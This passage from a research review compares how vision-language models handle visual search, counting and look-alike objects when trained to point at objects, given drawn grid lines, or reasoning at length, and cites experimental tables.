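In the search task, the models had to say whether a picture of 50 coloured letters contained, for example, a blue H. The pointing model and the direct-answer model were each trained on 2,000 pictures in which the target never appeared more than once. Both then did almost perfectly on new pictures with one target. When the researchers added more copies of the target, up to 50, only the pointing model stayed accurate. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct-answer model had evidently learned something other than how to find the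 letter.

In the counting task, the training pictures contained at most 10 objects and the test pictures 11 to 15. The pointing model still counted well, while the direct-answer model's accuracy fell to 0 percent on the larger counts. Pointing also generalised better on photographs, although both models had trouble there even with numbers they had trained on. Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 showed similar trends.

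The direct-answer results fit the definition of a shortcut, and the search result is stronger evidence for this than the counting result. In counting, the model's training included no correct answers above 10, so it could have learned never to give one. In the search task, the answers were still yes and no, so a limited range of answers cannot explain the failure.

However, both shortcuts arose during the researchers' own training, and neither is overlap counting. They show that Qwen2.5-VL readily learns a narrow rule when it has to answer immediately, but they don't show which rule it was already using on MATE.

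A separate study found a smaller difference. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four models on pictures of one to nine objects and tested them on pictures of 10 to 18.

| | Untrained, direct | Untrained, pointing | Trained, direct | Trained, pointing | Trained, counting the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.7% | 3.0% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
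| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.4% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19.2% | 9.3% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.8% | 24.4% | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

Direct answering kept 30 to 46 percent accuracy here, so accuracy does not always collapse to zero. This may be because Alghisi and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas Haputhanthri and colleagues retrained the whole model, which could then fit the training range more tightly.

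For the last column, a program counted the points the model had written instead of using its final answer. This doubled the score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the model often located the objects correctly but gave the wrong total. A model could similarly fail with look-alikes by writing down two positions correctly and then not using them.

The untrained models did worse when they pointed than when they answered directly. Prompting alone is therefore not enough, and these models have to learn to inspect objects one by one.

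### What the coordinates contribute

Training Qwen2.5-VL to point shifted much of its attention from distractors to the target, which supports the interference explanation. But Haputhanthri and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, so practice at the search task could explain some of the change.

Pointing training also changes several things at once. It makes the model take the objects in turn, teaches it to state positions, and leaves a written record it can refer back to. Haputhanthri and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training other versions on the counting task. One wrote a dot in place of each coordinate but still described every object in the same order. Another gave the description before the coordinates. Both did worse than the version that wrote the coordinates immediately before the description.

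When Alghisi and colleagues trained models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, accuracy on the larger counts fell by at least 60 points in all four models. Going through the objects one by one is therefore not enough, because the model also has to write where each one is.

This makes the result harder to attribute to one explanation. Writing the coordinates may reduce interference by directing attention to one place, but learning to write them also gives the model practice in reading position, which it needs if the weak-position explanation is right.

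Once the coordinates are written out, the trained models count from the text and hardly use the picture. When Alghisi and colleagues gave them the correct coordinates with a plain black image, the models counted almost as accurately as before. When one point was deleted from the list, the models did not recover the missing object from the picture. If a model wrote the wrong coordinates for a red cylinder, it would probably not use the picture to correct the mistake.

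### Search heads

A model could in principle write plausible coordinates without attending to the objects in turn. To check whether this happens, Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, they calculated the centre of its attention on the picture. In layer 19 this centre closely matched the coordinates, although nobody had trained the attention directly.

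The researchers then tested whether the attention caused the model to write those coordinates. They recorded the attention pattern as the model wrote one point, B, and inserted it when the model was about to write a different point, A. This made the model more likely to write B's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19 and came from a small group of attention heads, which they call **search heads**.

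The swaps also showed that the model keeps some record of how far it has got. If B came later in the model's usual order, the model continued with the object after B and skipped those in between. If the researchers inserted the pattern for an object the model had already counted, it continued with the objects it had not reached instead of starting again from there.

Qwen2.5-VL has search heads too. Blocking a few of them from attending to the picture sharply reduced accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads made little difference. So pointing involves an internal search from object to object. But these tests used counting, where the model must visit every object and never has to choose one.

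### Pointing without training

Newer models can point without special training, but pointing seldom makes them more accurate. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models a simple tool for counting. The model supplied coordinates, a program drew numbered tags there, and the model saw the tagged picture before it continued. The table shows results on 50 pictures of up to 60 dots. The pointing error is the typical distance between a correctly placed tag and its object, as a share of the picture's shorter side, and was measured on photographs as well as dot pictures.

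| | Pointing error | Score without tags | Score with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.16% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.51% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.87% | 48% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.07% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.19% | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.94% | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.39% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.41% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.04% | 48% | 18% |

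Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly improved, and the four least precise models each lost at least 10 points. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, tags raised four models' scores, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 65.6 to 78.9 percent, was unlikely to be due to chance.

Jia and colleagues conclude that models benefit from pointing only if they can point precisely. This matters for the weak-position explanation, because a model that cannot place a mark accurately may inspect the wrong object or empty space. The two strongest Gemini models had little to gain from pointing, since they could already count the dots.

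In another test, models had to place one tag at a time and look at the result before placing the next. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then put fewer tags on empty space (6 per 100 objects instead of 22), but it tended to stop before it had reached every dot, and its score fell slightly, from 54.4 to 51.5 percent.

### Drawing lines on the picture

Another approach changes the image instead of the model. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows and, in most tasks, told the model to scan them in order. The lines should reduce interference because each row contains fewer objects than the whole image.

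The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In flat pictures of 20 to 50 letters, GPT-4o's search score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.30 to 0.40. This score combines accuracy on pictures with and without the target, so a model that always answered "no" would get 0. Gains in 3D scenes were smaller, partly because GPT-4o already scored 0.91 there.

Drawing the lines helped more than written instructions alone. The ordinary search prompt already told the models to describe every shape before answering, and adding the lines still helped. For GPT-4o, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt worked less well than the lines on all four tasks in the study. Telling it to treat an unmarked picture as four rows also produced worse descriptions than drawing the rows.

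The researchers then varied the lines to see which features mattered for GPT-4o.

| | Search score | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No lines | 0.48 | 16.9% |
| Numbered rows | 0.73 | 31.6% |
| Rows without numbers | 0.70 | 19.1% |
| Columns | 0.76 | 16.7% |
| Grid | 0.72 | 17.4% |

Every way of dividing the picture helped search about equally, which fits the idea that there is less interference when each part contains fewer competing objects. Only the numbered rows helped much with counting.

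Some of the counting gains may come from multiplication rather than careful inspection. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with lines was 45 percent for 12 objects, 59 percent for 16 and 77 percent for 20, but only 13 percent for 14 and 10 percent for 18. There were four rows, and the three high scores are for numbers divisible by four. The model may have multiplied as if each row held the same number of objects. Its score of 41 percent for 10 objects doesn't fit this pattern, so the explanation is at best partial.

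The test closest to the look-alike problem asked where one object was in relation to another, such as above and to the left. Adding lines raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.0 to 52.5 percent in flat pictures. Qwen2.5-VL gained 1.5 points there and 4.5 points in 3D scenes, but lost 3 points on photographs. The prompt for these questions described the lines as an aid for comparing the objects and did not ask for a scan. The gains could therefore have come from judging positions more accurately, whether or not interference decreased.

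### When reasoning follows the wrong object

Written reasoning can also carry a distractor's features into the answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) took photographs with one main object, such as a dog, and added one to four other objects as distractors. They then asked four open reasoning models which of nine classes the main object belonged to. Adding more distractors lowered the models' accuracy but did not make them reason for longer.

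The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Bae and colleagues counted the visual attributes each model mentioned and calculated the share that belonged to the added objects. When the added objects suggested a different class, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was above 97 percent if this share was below 20 percent and close to zero if it was over half.

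A model might write more about the wrong object because it has already selected that object as its answer. A test of this possibility blocked attention from the final answer to the distractor's attributes in the reasoning, and accuracy rose. Blocking attention to the target's attributes lowered accuracy, so the written attributes do influence the answer.

Prompting a model to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's attributes improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Such a prompt might help even less in a scene with look-alikes, because a model could describe the wrong cylinder as large, metal and cylindrical, and the description would fit the right one equally well.

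### Does more reasoning mean more inspection?

Wick measured search effort by the number of reasoning tokens, much as psychologists use people's response times. The main experiment had 400 pictures of 4 to 32 letters. Half required finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts, and in the other half colour alone was enough to find the T.

When colour alone was enough to find the target, each extra letter added at most half a token. When the models had to combine features and the target was present, each extra letter added 5.0 tokens for GPT-5.5, 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. Across all the conditions, GPT-5.5's token use also correlated with people's response times (a correlation of 0.73).

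This looks like inspection one letter at a time, but not all the results fit. People slow down more when the target is absent, by 25.7 milliseconds per letter compared with 9.2 when it is present, because they have to check more of the display. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, adding only 2.9 tokens per letter without a target. Wick suggests that the models' effort may go into confirming a target they have found. But when all the letters were black and the target was a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, using 12.5 tokens per letter without a target and 3.8 with one.

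Token counts also cannot show what the model did with the tokens, since it might just write more about busier pictures. Wick blurred some of the displays to test whether the extra tokens came from difficulty reading small letters. For GPT-5.5 they mostly did not, except when the blur was extreme.

Extra reasoning improved accuracy only slightly when the same model ran with and without it. With 32 letters and a target defined by a combination of features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 percent in its standard mode and 98 percent with extended thinking, a difference of about four pictures in 50. Claude Opus 4.8 found the black T every time using three or four tokens. But when it had to confirm that no bar in a set of vertical bars was tilted, it was right only 51 times out of 100, again with almost no reasoning. GPT-5.5 made no errors on those pictures and typically used 241 tokens. Wick let Opus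 decide how much to reason, so the comparison does not show whether more reasoning would have corrected its errors.

### Look-alikes remain untested

None of these experiments tested whether one-by-one inspection makes models choose look-alikes less often when position alone identifies the target. The closest evidence comes from Alghisi and colleagues, whose generated pictures each contained only copies of one object, such as 14 blue stars. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located every copy correctly in 88 percent of the pictures with 10 to 18 objects. The model can therefore learn to give identical objects separate positions, at least on a nine-by-nine grid, but counting did not require it to pick out one particular copy.

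A direct test would be to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point, using questions that never depend on position, and then give it MATE's coordinates-only questions. A second copy would be trained on the same pictures to answer immediately, without pointing. The pictures should include pairs of look-alikes side by side, so the test does not also depend on judging depth.

The coordinates the pointing model wrote would help identify the cause of any remaining errors. If it put the two cylinders in the wrong order, it had misread their positions. If it wrote the right order but still chose between the list entries almost at random, it would be more likely that it had learned to rely on attributes, provided it could match the two sets of coordinates when asked to do only that.

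If the errors disappeared, either inspection or practice with coordinates could have removed them. To find out which, the researchers could ask the pointing model to answer some questions without writing any points first. If it did well only when it pointed first, the inspection removed the errors. If it did equally well both ways, training had probably improved how it reads or uses position.
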